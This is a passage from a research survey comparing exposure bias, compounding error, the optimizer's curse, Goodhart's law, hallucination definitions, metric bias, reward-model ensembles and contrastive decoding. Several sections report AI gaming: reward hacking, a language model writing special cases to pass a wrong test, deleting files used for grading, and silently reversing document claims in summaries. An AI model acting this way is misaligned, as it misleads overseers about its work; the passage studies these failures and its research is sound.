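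*A Dagger by Any Other Name* (2016), a post on Hal Daumé III's blog, argues that scheduled sampling is essentially DAgger applied to neural networks, with different schedules for phasing out the correct words. Daumé had a stake in the comparison as a developer of SEARN, but the post also identifies a real difference. Suppose the correct sentence is "The little bird flew into the mailbox" and the model has written "The bird". A sensible expert would continue with "flew". Scheduled sampling still uses the third word of the original sentence as the target, which trains the model to write "The bird bird".

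DAgger's guarantee depends on an expert who responds to what the system actually did, so it does not cover scheduled sampling. Such an expert is hard to build for text. In a comment on the post, a member of Ranzato's group reported that trying to compute the continuation with the best BLEU score often produced ungrammatical sentences. DAgger is easier to apply to tasks where the correct next step is easy to determine even after a mistake. For example, *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) trains a system that searches for several documents in sequence, where a wrong document distorts all the later searches. The paper can use DAgger directly because the list of relevant documents is enough to determine what to look for next, whatever the system has already found.

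### How fast the errors grow in practice

A bound describes the worst case, and measurements on text suggest that actual models stay far from it. Arora and colleagues had a small GPT-2 model continue 20,000 Wikipedia prompts, up to 512 tokens. The expert was a version of the model with extra training on Wikipedia. Accumulated error grew faster than length, at a rate they describe as near-quadratic. But it exceeded $T\varepsilon$ by only about 61 percent when the model always chose the most likely word, and by 39 percent when it sampled words according to their probabilities. At 512 tokens, an error of $T^2\varepsilon$ would exceed $T\varepsilon$ by about 51,000 percent.

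He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, found even less growth. They had a model continue openings taken from either real text or its own output, then scored the continuations. The ratio of the two BLEU scores stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for openings of 20 to 60 words. Shuffling the words of the real openings did more damage, with ratios of 1.06 to 1.10, though the model still produced fairly good text. In Ross and colleagues' terms, the model seems able to recover. He and colleagues used shorter texts and a different scale of error than Arora and colleagues, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

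In a later measurement from finance, *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) compares generated sequences of 500 market messages with real ones and finds that they diverge 3.1 times as much in the last 25 messages as in the first 25. If errors per step grew in proportion to position, as quadratic growth requires, the ratio would be nearly 40. This comparison is rough because divergence is not the same as a mistake rate.

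### The name in image and video models

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little at each step. It is trained on real images with noise added, but in use it works from its own unfinished image from the previous step. *Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (2023) calls this mismatch "exposure bias", as language researchers do, and reports that the error accumulates greatly as the number of steps increases. Its remedy is to add extra noise to the training inputs. This is closer to feeding a language model random words than to DAgger, because the errors in training come from a random number generator rather than the model.

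*Elucidating the Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (2023) proposes measuring the mismatch at step $t$ by

$$\delta_t = \left(\sqrt{\beta'_t} - \sqrt{\bar\beta_t}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar\beta_t$ is the variance of the noisy images in training and $\beta'_t$ is their variance in use. This correlates strongly with a standard measure of image quality, but it would miss an image with the right variance and the wrong content. One source of error is also new. *Frequency Regulation for Exposure Bias Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes part of the drift to the numerical solver, which approximates a continuous process in a limited number of steps. Text generation has no equivalent, so the feedback is the same but the errors that start it partly differ.

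Video models that generate frames from their own earlier frames also have this problem. *Self Forcing* (Xun Huang and colleagues, 2025) reduces it by training the model on its own frames. This may not be enough for *world models*, which predict the results of an agent's possible actions. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) argues that training on a model's own predictions corrects errors only on familiar sequences, and that planning fails because of states that neither kind of training covers. As a result, prediction error falls but the agent does no better at its task. The proof assumes that the model's own predictions never reach those states during training, which may not always be true.

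### Results that weaken the quadratic bound

The quadratic bound treats $\varepsilon$ as fixed while $T$ grows. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this can be too pessimistic. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner uses the same parameters at every step and could in principle match the expert exactly. Behavior cloning that maximizes the probability of the expert's actions then fits the probability of whole runs. The chance that the learner ever leaves the expert's path is at most of the order of

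$$\frac{\log |\Pi|}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of rules the learner chooses among. The length of the task does not appear. A learner that leaves the path loses at most $T$, so the cost grows in proportion to $T$ even without DAgger. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, with total reward scaled to be comparable across lengths, longer tasks did not increase the cost.

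Quadratic growth can return if the learner has separate parameters for each step. The number of demonstrations needed also grows with $T^2$ in the worst case for experts who act partly at random. Human writers are experts of this kind, since a sentence rarely has only one acceptable next word. Foster and colleagues prove that even consulting the expert during training would not help in this case without further assumptions, so the growth cannot come only from the drift that DAgger corrects.

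Real models also cannot match human writers exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, showed that in this situation, even with unlimited data, next-word training can produce a model with about $T$ times the error of the best available model. They treat "error amplification" and "exposure bias" as two names for one phenomenon.

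*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small error on each bit adds up over a sequence. Each sequence has 100 bits. In 99 percent of contexts the bits are fair coin flips, and in the remaining 1 percent they are all ones. The model has a single setting between 0 and 1. At 0, it treats every bit as a fair flip, so it is wrong only in the rare context. But training penalizes it for all 100 bits of each rare sequence, which pushes the setting to 1. In the common context, the chance of a one then rises from 50 to about 52.5 percent, which shifts the expected number of ones in 100 bits by half a standard deviation.

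Each bit in this example is independent of the ones before it, so nothing drifts, and training the model on its own output would change nothing. Jiang and colleagues prove that a different learning method can reduce the worst-case factor from about $T$ to about $\sqrt{T}$. They also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method that returns a model of the same kind can do better in general.

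The mathematical structure shared by imitation learning and text generation is unusually clear because text generation is a special case of imitation learning. The mathematics does not show that errors growing with length always have the same cause, since they can come from feedback or from a model too simple for its data.

### Choosing the best by a noisy score

A planner that searches a flawed world model for the best predicted outcome will tend to choose plans that the model overrates. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*, a name from James Smith and Robert Winkler's 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even when the estimates are right on average, the estimate for the chosen plan will usually be too high.

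If several candidates all have a true value of 0, and each one's score is that value plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score has an expected value above 0 that rises with the number of candidates. With two candidates, the higher score is the average of the two scores plus half the gap between them. The average has an expected value of 0 and the gap has an expected value of $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, so the higher score has an expected value of $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56.

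In the right half of the table, the only change is that the candidates' true values vary as much as the noise does. Half of the winner's score then comes from its true value rather than from noise.

| Candidates | Equal values: winner's score | Winner's true value | Varying values: winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
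| 100 | 2.51 | 0 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate toward the value expected beforehand. In the right half of the table, that means halving every score. This removes the disappointment but doesn't change the ranking or the choice.

The same calculation applies to *Q-learning*, a reinforcement learning method that estimates how much reward will follow from each action. It updates each estimate using the highest estimate among the actions available next. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz pointed out in 1993 that noise in the estimates therefore makes them too high on average. With ten equally good actions and the noise assumed above, the highest estimate is on average 1.54 too high. Later updates use the inflated estimates, so the error accumulates. If the noise never averaged out and the method discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.9, the overestimate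 would settle at $0.9 \times 1.54 / (1 - 0.9)$, or about 13.9.

Hado van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) keeps two sets of estimates, one to choose the action and the other to estimate its value. If every action's true value is 0 and the noise in the two sets is independent, the second estimate of the chosen action's value is 0 on average. Program repair researchers similarly judge a patch by tests the repair system never saw, and a translation researcher can avoid metric bias by evaluating with a metric that did not choose the translation. The three cases therefore share a selection effect and a remedy for the inflated score. The remedy works only to the extent that the second score's errors are independent of the first's, which is doubtful for two translation metrics trained on the same human ratings.

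### What the noise model leaves out

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied a related failure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and then selected or trained a language model's answers using the smaller ones. As they optimized harder, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they picked the best of $n$ answers, the curve

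$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}},$$

fitted the large model's score well, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ estimated from the data.

The noise model cannot produce that fall. In the table, the winner's true value either stays at 0 or keeps rising with the number of candidates, so picking the best of a thousand would never be worse than picking the best of ten. The optimizer's curse therefore explains why the proxy score is inflated in over-optimization, but not why the answers get worse.

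David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail when it is optimized. The last column lists cases discussed earlier, some of which could go in more than one row.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Possible case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also chooses favorable noise | Metric bias in translation |
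| Extremal | The usual link between score and goal breaks down at extreme scores | Krcah's creature on a pole |
| Causal | Someone raises the score by a route that does not affect the goal | The deleted answer files |
| Adversarial | People with other aims exploit the measure | Campbell's social indicators |

The simple noise model covers only the regressional variant. A second, independent score would correct the inflation in that variant, but it would not stop a program from deleting the files used for grading. The name "Goodhart's law" therefore covers several mathematical structures, and two failures called by that name may have different ones.

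Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition of reward hacking has no noise at all. Let $J_V(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a way of behaving, or *policy*, $\pi$, and let $J_U(\pi)$ be its average proxy reward. The proxy is *hackable* if some change of policy from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ gives

$$J_U(\pi') > J_U(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_V(\pi') < J_V(\pi).$$

A proxy reward can be hackable even when it is nearly perfect. For example, a cleaning robot's owner might value time spent on the kitchen and the bathroom equally, while the robot's proxy reward counts an hour in the bathroom as only 0.9 of an hour in the kitchen. If the robot switches from cleaning the bathroom all the time to cleaning the kitchen 95 percent of the time and idling for the rest, its proxy reward rises from 0.90 to 0.95, but its true reward falls from 1 to 0.95.

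Skalse and colleagues proved that this is typical. If a system can mix its behaviors freely, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the rewards is the same for every policy. Outside these two cases, some small change in behavior raises one reward and lowers the other, because average reward depends linearly on how the system spends its time. If the system has only a limited list of policies, a proxy can differ from the true reward and still be unhackable.

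The definition covers failures that could happen, even if an optimizer would not produce them. For example, a robot that maximized the imperfect reward would clean the kitchen all day and also earn the highest possible true reward. Almost every proxy is hackable when policies can vary freely, so the fact that two failures both involve hackable proxies gives little reason to think they have anything else in common.

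### A single definition of hallucination

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to bring the many meanings of "hallucination" under one formula. They first posted the paper in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026. Their definition requires an evaluator to specify three things:

- the *reference world* $W$, which determines what counts as true and could be an article, a database or the state of a web page
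- the *view* $V$, the part of that world that the model can see
- the *conflict policy* $P$, which says which source wins when sources disagree.

The evaluator then splits the model's output $y$ into a set of separate claims, $C(y)$, and judges each one true, false or unknown. For an input $x$, the output is a hallucination if

$$T_{W,P}(x, c) = \text{false} \quad \text{for at least one } c \in C(y),$$

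where $T$ is the judgment.

In the opening example, a model is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". When asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call this answer a hallucination, while a question-answering researcher might not. Filling in the three parts shows where the two researchers disagree.

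| | Summarization | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Reference world | The passage | Facts about the real world |
| View | The passage | The passage and whatever the model learned in training |
| Conflict policy | The passage overrides outside knowledge | Real-world facts override the passage |
| "Holmes has no real address" | False | True |
| Verdict | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |

One researcher is asking about faithfulness and the other about factuality, and the definition makes each of them say so.

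The reply also claims that Holmes is fictional. The passage neither supports nor contradicts this, so a summarization researcher could mark the claim unknown, and an unknown claim is not a hallucination under this definition. Maynez and colleagues would have marked it as an extrinsic hallucination, because the source does not support it. Liu and colleagues can reach the same result by adding a rule that the source is complete, as they do in an example about a company's earnings, so that whatever it omits is treated as false. Extrinsic errors were far more common than intrinsic ones in Maynez and colleagues' data, so changing this one rule could remove most of the hallucinations a benchmark counts.

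### Whether so general a definition explains anything

Liu and colleagues' formula defines hallucination by a symptom, which may have several causes. It refers only to the model's output and the reference world, although their description of hallucination as "inaccurate (internal) world modeling" sounds like a claim about its cause. They say they want to exclude cases where a model knows it is uncertain but has learned to sound confident, but under the formula, a false statement from such a model is still a hallucination. They also write elsewhere that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could still hallucinate by being overconfident.

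This definition of hallucination is also very broad. A model that answers "5" when asked for 2 + 2 hallucinates if the reference world is arithmetic. An agent also hallucinates if it tries to click a "Submit" button on a page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". Almost any error fits the definition once an evaluator has restated it as a false claim. For an action such as a click, someone must first decide what belief the action implies.

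Liu and colleagues argue that a common definition is useful even if summarization, question answering and web navigation need different engineering, because the common structure helps predict which remedies will work where. For example, retrieving documents helps a model answer factual questions when its reference world is made up of documents, because the model can then see more of that world. Retrieval does much less for an agent whose reference world is the state of a program. The framework could also explain how a model might become more faithful in its summaries but less accurate about the world, since the two tests use different reference worlds. Liu and colleagues describe the framework as diagnostic and do not claim that it eliminates the choices an evaluator has to make.

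This is a fair defense of the definition as a checklist but a weaker one of the definition as an explanation, because anyone who knows that an agent lacks information about a program's state can already predict that an encyclopedia won't help. The bound on compounding errors predicted a rate of growth that researchers could measure, and the measured growth was far below the worst case. Liu and colleagues' formula makes no comparable prediction, so no rate of hallucination could be evidence against it.

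They do suggest a way to get predictions from the framework, using worlds whose complete state is available to a program. In chess, for example, a program can check whether White can capture Black's queen in one move. A researcher can then show a model either the whole board or the board and the moves that led to it, and count its false claims about the position in each case. If the model made fewer false claims when it was given the moves, the experiment would show that the missing information had caused some of the errors, at least in chess.

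## Experiments on whether causes and remedies are shared

The chess experiment that Liu and colleagues proposed would change the information available to a model and count the resulting errors. Other researchers have already run experiments that involve two tasks or two named failures. Some change how a model trains or picks its output, which makes them better evidence about causes and remedies than a shared symptom or formula, but most change more than one thing at once.

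### Uncertainty in captions and table descriptions

By 2021, researchers had blamed hallucination on word patterns in captioning, on mismatched training texts in data-to-text generation and on unfamiliar subject matter in translation. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, suspected a common theme, which is that the model is unsure what to write next. They measured this by the entropy of its prediction,

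$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability the model gives to word $v$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and grows as it spreads probability over more words.

Researchers trained four captioning models and found that all four hallucinated objects more often when entropy was high. They also checked 400 verbs per model by hand, because captions can get actions wrong too.

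| Model | Unsuitable verbs, entropy up to 0.8 | 1.6–2.4 | 3.2–4.0 | Above 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 0% | 2.3% | 15.7% | 31.0% |
| Att2In | 0% | 3.4% | 12.1% | 22.0% |
| BUTD | 0% | 1.9% | 17.2% | 25.5% |
| Transformer | 3.0% | 6.6% | 12.0% | 43.8% |

The trend is clear, though some of the groups are probably small. The last figure in the table could come from as few as 7 verbs out of 16.

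For data-to-text generation, they trained a model to describe Wikipedia tables, ranked its sentences by average entropy and had people judge the top, middle and bottom 5 percent. The share of faithful sentences was 41.3 percent at high entropy, 78.9 percent in the middle and 99.0 percent at low entropy. The share of fluent sentences rose about as steeply, from 46.0 to 87.3 to 100 percent, so high entropy may mark inputs that the model handles badly in general. Entropy is a warning sign in both tasks, but that does not show that their failures share a cause.

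Xiao and Wang then tried a remedy. Ordinary *beam search* builds several candidate sentences word by word and keeps the most probable. Their version subtracts a penalty, $\lambda$ times the uncertainty, from each candidate's score. It worked best when they penalized only the part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement among five separately trained copies of the model.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Captions: hallucinated objects | Captions: objects named | Table descriptions: faithful | Table descriptions: fluent |
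|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 7,328 | 79% | 92% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 7,195 | 84% | 83% |
| 20 | 4.9% | 7,078 | 80% | 73% |
| 80 | 3.6% | 6,493 | – | – |

The evidence that the remedy transfers is weak. In captioning, the largest penalty removed about 170 hallucinated objects, but also about 670 real ones. In the table descriptions, the improvement from 79 to 84 percent was measured on only 100 sentences per setting and could easily be due to chance. The improvement nearly disappeared at the next setting, while fluency kept falling.

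Penalizing the other part of the uncertainty, the average spread of each copy's own predictions, produced generic captions such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for". At the highest setting, 28.4 percent of captions were generic. The quoted caption is false, but CHAIR doesn't count it as an error because it names no objects.

### Training on the model's own output

*On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) tested whether exposure bias, which comes from training a model only to continue correct text, causes hallucination. Wang and Sennrich trained German–English systems on medical text and tested them on law, computing, the Koran and film subtitles, much as Koehn and Knowles had done in 2017. One system translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it", and a Koranic warning about people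 who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", which presumably came from a medicine leaflet.

The intervention was *minimum risk training*. The model generates four translations of a training sentence and is trained to make those with higher BLEU scores more probable, so it learns from its own output. Two bilingual annotators then judged 500 translations from each system on the unfamiliar domains. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source.

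With the new training, the hallucination rate fell from 35 to 29 percent in one pair of systems and from 33 to 26 percent in another, which also used a standard technique against overconfidence. Both reductions were statistically significant, so exposure bias may explain some of the hallucinations, but about four-fifths remained. On medical text, the systems without the new training hallucinated in only 1 to 2 percent of cases.

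Part of the reduction in hallucinations may also come from how they are defined. After the new training, the Koranic warning became "Do not apply to dleugner", which mangles the German word for a denier. The annotators rated this output as neither fluent nor adequate, so it no longer counted as a hallucination. Wang and Sennrich reasonably prefer it to the earlier output, a sentence about driving, but neither translation is correct.

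They proposed that a model with exposure bias relies too much on the words it has already written. In support, they found that after the first few words, the ordinary system gave random medical sentences about the same probability as correct translations. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) followed up by measuring how much the source sentence influences each word. The source had less influence when the researchers forced the model to continue an unrelated opening. But *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* reports that the source had slightly more influence on hallucinations the model produced itself, after researchers had misspelled or inserted words in the input. Forcing the opening may have caused the lower source influence, although altered inputs and unfamiliar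 domains could also cause hallucination in different ways.

If exposure bias were also a major cause of invented objects, training a captioning model on its own captions should make it invent fewer objects. Rohrbach and colleagues had already published a rough test of this in 2018, comparing ordinary training with training that rewards a model's own captions for a high CIDEr score.

| Captioning model | Captions with an absent object, ordinary training | Trained on CIDEr |
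|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown-BB | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| TopDown | 8.4% | 13.6% |

Hallucination rose in three of the five models, fell in one and stayed level in one. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) also found that this kind of training makes captioning models hallucinate more.

Another comparison by Rohrbach and colleagues suggests why. They tested a model that was rewarded during training for captions that a second network could not distinguish from human ones. Its hallucination rate was 8.2 percent, compared with 10.7 percent for the same model with ordinary training, but its CIDEr score was much lower. Both methods train the model on its own captions, but they reward different qualities and mostly had opposite effects. For captions, the choice of reward seems to matter more than training the model on its own output.

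This makes the translation result harder to interpret, because minimum risk training also introduces a new reward, BLEU. To isolate exposure bias, an experimenter would have to keep the reward fixed and change only whether the model continues its own text or text written by a person.

### Choosing translations by a metric

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, studied the effects of selecting translations by an automatic metric. They used the language model Gemini 1.0 Pro to generate 128 translations of each passage. In the main method, the metric compares each translation with all the others, and the system keeps the one most similar to the rest on average. The baseline was *greedy decoding*, which produces a single translation by always taking the most probable next word.

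Selecting by MetricX, a neural network trained to predict human ratings, improved the MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.66. The score on XCOMET-XXL, a different neural metric, also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5. But the score on chrF, which counts matching sequences of characters, fell from 57.2 to 50.3.

To test which metrics were reliable, human annotators marked errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Translations selected by a single neural metric were generally no better than those from greedy decoding, and for some language pairs they were significantly worse. Evaluating with a different neural metric therefore does not solve the problem, although translation researchers had often assumed it would.

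In one example, a seller says in Chinese that an item has not shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. Selecting by either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL produced a translation in which the seller does not have the item in stock. The selection procedure caused this unsupported output, since greedy decoding translated the sentence correctly. In Chinese–English user reviews, selecting by MetricX reduced the average penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. The two families of failure can therefore share a cause, at least when the proxy favors fluency over accuracy.

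The remedy was an ensemble in which several metrics each rank the 128 candidates, and the system picks the one with the best average rank. The best ensemble was significantly better than greedy decoding overall, and it came first in five of the six language pairs. Only one person rated each translation, so the figures for individual language pairs are less certain.

Kovacs and colleagues describe metric bias as an instance of reward hacking, so they were not rediscovering it. The following year, *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) introduced another name, *metric interference*, for a somewhat wider problem that includes using a metric to choose training data. It also cites the earlier work.

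When a system selected English–Chinese translations by the neural metric COMET, individual translations with an unchanged chrF score still gained nearly 2 COMET points on average. Between ordinary systems, a gain of that size normally means that people prefer the higher-scoring system about 95 percent of the time. Selecting by BLEURT, another neural metric, also inflated COMET scores, though by less. The two metrics' scores have a correlation of 0.75, probably because their developers used similar training data and architectures.

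### Ensembles of reward models

Chatbot developers use *reward models*, networks trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They then train the chatbot to score well, or have it write several answers and keep the one that scores highest. In 2023, a year before the translation study, two groups tested whether ensembles of reward models prevent over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

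Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used Gao, Schulman and Hilton's setup, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human raters. They trained five small reward models on its preference labels and combined their scores cautiously, either by taking the lowest or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement. Selecting among up to 12,500 answers this way produced no over-optimization. The final gold score was up to about 30 percent higher than with single reward models, and up to about 75 percent higher when they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Averaging the scores still led to over-optimization with the flipped labels. When they trained the chatbot on the combined scores, they also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original model to prevent over-optimization.

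In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch and turned each into several reward models. This let them compare ensembles built from different language models with ensembles built from the same one. The table gives the results for selecting the best of several summaries of Reddit posts.

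| Scored by | Selected summary preferred to an unselected one |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five reward models from one language model | 87.3% |
| Five reward models from five language models | 90% |

These judgments came from a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so they may be too favorable. Evaluation with a separate language model, which had not been trained on the preference data, showed more over-optimization when the researchers used the reward models for training.

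All members of the ensemble also shared some errors. About 8 percent of the chatbot answers in the preference data were lists, but after the chatbot was trained on the ensemble's score, roughly half of its answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages. Summaries of news articles, which were rewarded for agreeing with the article, became shorter and left out numbers.

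A little algebra explains the limit. Suppose reward model $i$ gives an answer the score $V + b + e_i$, where $V$ is the answer's true value, $b$ is an error that all the models make and $e_i$ is an error of its own. The average of $m$ models is

$$V + b + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e_i.$$

If five models have independent errors of equal size, the typical size of the last term falls by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, but $b$ does not change. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for the trained chatbot, which ends up optimized for the biased average.

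Ensembles help with both translation metrics and reward models, and errors shared by their members limit them in both cases. This is decent evidence for a shared remedy, but the ensembles were built differently. The best one in translation combined neural metrics with simple counts of matching words and characters, while the reward models in each ensemble were all trained with the same recipe. In Coste and colleagues' study, they differed only in the random starting point of the final layer and the order of the training data. The translation result is a reason to try combining reward models of different designs, but it does not show that this would stop a chatbot from writing too many lists.

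*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which follows Coste and colleagues' setup, found reward hacking even when no labels were flipped to add noise, though flipping them made it worse. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer questions about charts and rewarded only the format of the answer. The reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. Reward hacking thus also occurs in models that work with images, but an ensemble of such rewards would not help, since none of them depends on whether the answer is right.

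### Cheating learned from honest solutions

A 2025 forum post, *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, describes how a model learned to cheat on tests although its training examples were all honest. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with a few visible tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass that test only by writing a special case for it, which the researchers counted as cheating.

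1. They told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases. It cheated 28 percent of the time.
2. They sampled ten answers per problem and kept only honest ones, using a language model and their own inspection to remove the rest. This left 146 examples.
3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples, but deleted the instruction that had encouraged cheating.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated more often than the original. A second copy, trained on the same answers with the instruction left in, cheated less often. The honest answers included the model's written reasoning. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. The researchers conclude that training strengthened this way of thinking along with the honest solutions.

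The conclusion is plausible, but the experiments did not include a model trained on the solutions without the reasoning, which would have tested it directly. Training on the same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot before training. Every model still cheated more than it did when trained with the instruction left in.

The researchers say this is almost certainly not why leading models cheat. Still, the experiment shows that task gaming, one of the two things people call "reward hacking", does not require a reward for cheating. Better labels for the final answers would not have helped, because the labels were already correct. One could still call the labels an incomplete proxy, since they did not cover the reasoning. The cause would then be familiar, but the remedy would have to change what the labels cover.

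### Faithful or true

A remedy for false statements can make summaries less faithful. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that presented a claim as the finding of a large study. The two documents in a pair were identical except that one made a claim the model would accept and the other made a conflicting claim. They asked 22 versions of various language models to summarize both, and measured

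$$\text{gap} = \text{faithful rate}_{\text{accepted}} - \text{faithful rate}_{\text{conflicting}}.$$

A model that only reports what it reads has a gap of zero, but every version had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points.

The best evidence about the cause comes from comparing training stages of one model. Tulu-3 70B had a gap of 4.2 points after training on example answers and 31.2 points after *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. On sensitive subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, the share of conflicting documents that the model summarized faithfully fell from 90.9 to 36.3 percent, while the share whose claim it reversed without saying so rose from 6.2 to 46.9 percent.

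If the document's claim was false, a factuality test would count such a reversal as an improvement. Zahraei and colleagues measured only faithfulness, so their results do not show how much more truthful the summaries became. Their gap also includes refusals, which are unhelpful but do not mislead anyone about the document. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on sensitive subjects it refused to summarize 46.6 percent of the conflicting documents and silently reversed only 1.3 percent.

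Even among faithfulness errors, a remedy for one type can worsen another. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) examines models that answer questions from retrieved documents, which may contradict what the models learned in training. One earlier method, COIECD, reduced one type of error by 8.6 percent on average but increased misreadings of the documents by up to 12.8 percent. A single faithfulness score could have hidden this trade-off. The paper's own method reduced both types of error, by 6.8 and 1.6 percent, so the trade-off can be avoided.

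### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would apply one intervention in several subfields and judge the results by each subfield's own measure. To study unsupported output, for example, researchers could remove unsupported details from the training texts for captions, news summaries, basketball reports and speech transcripts, then retrain the models.

Researchers would need a control in which they delete the same amount of supported text, because shorter training texts may teach a model to write less and so make fewer errors. They could then count absent objects in captions, unsupported claims in summaries, wrong statistics in basketball reports, and words transcribed from recordings without speech. They should also count the correct details in each output, since Xiao and Wang's penalty removed more real objects than invented ones.

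The samples would also have to be much larger than in most of these studies. Researchers would need to judge about 940 outputs per condition, compared with Xiao and Wang's 100, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement from 79 to 84 percent.

A similar experiment on proxy exploitation could take one rule for combining scores and apply it to translation metrics, reward models and program tests. People would judge the translations and chatbot answers, and the programs would be run on tests that weren't used to select them. The researchers would have to vary how similar the scores in each ensemble are, because an ensemble of near-copies could fail in all three fields even if a more varied one would work.

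## What separate work duplicated, lost and gained

Between 2015 and 2025, researchers on six kinds of system published nearly the same remedy for output that depends too little on the input. Most of them now call it *contrastive decoding*. The dates and reference lists of their papers help show who borrowed the idea, who rediscovered it, and how long it took to spread between subfields.

### The rule

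A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the system normally picks a probable one. Contrastive decoding obtains these probabilities twice, with the input and without it, and lowers the score of words that the model would have produced anyway. The score of a word $v$ is

$$(1+a)\,\log p(v \mid \text{input}) - a\,\log p(v \mid \text{no input}),$$

where both probabilities also depend on the words so far. The number $a$ sets the strength of the correction, and $a = 0$ gives ordinary decoding.

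Suppose a captioning model has written "a plate of food and a", and the photograph shows a spoon. With $a = 1$, the score is $\log(p_1^2/p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the first and second probabilities. For "fork", these are 0.40 and 0.50, so the score is $\log(0.40^2/0.50) = \log 0.32$.

| Next word | Probability with the image | Without the image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| fork | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
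| spoon | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| trident | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |

Ordinary decoding picks "fork". The rule ranks "spoon" above "fork", because the image makes "spoon" more likely and "fork" less likely. But it ranks "trident" first, because the model gives that word a very low probability with the image and an even lower one without it. Several of the groups ran into this side effect and dealt with it in different ways.

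### From dull replies to invented facts

In the earliest of the six papers, *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues studied chatbots that answered almost everything with "I don't know", even when asked their name. They scored each reply by $\log p(\text{reply} \mid \text{message}) - \lambda \log p(\text{reply})$, which is the contrastive formula divided by $1 + a$, with $\lambda = a/(1+a)$. They credited the idea to speech recognition research from 1986. On film dialogue, the rule raised the BLEU score from 1.28 to 1.74 and increased the variety of word pairs nearly fivefold. It also produced ungrammatical replies, so they applied the penalty only to the first few words.

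This remedy was for dull replies such as "I don't know", which are a different problem from hallucination because they usually don't make unsupported claims. But the suspected cause was much the same. Li and colleagues blamed the model's preference for phrases that are common in its training data, whatever the message, and later researchers explained hallucination in similar terms.

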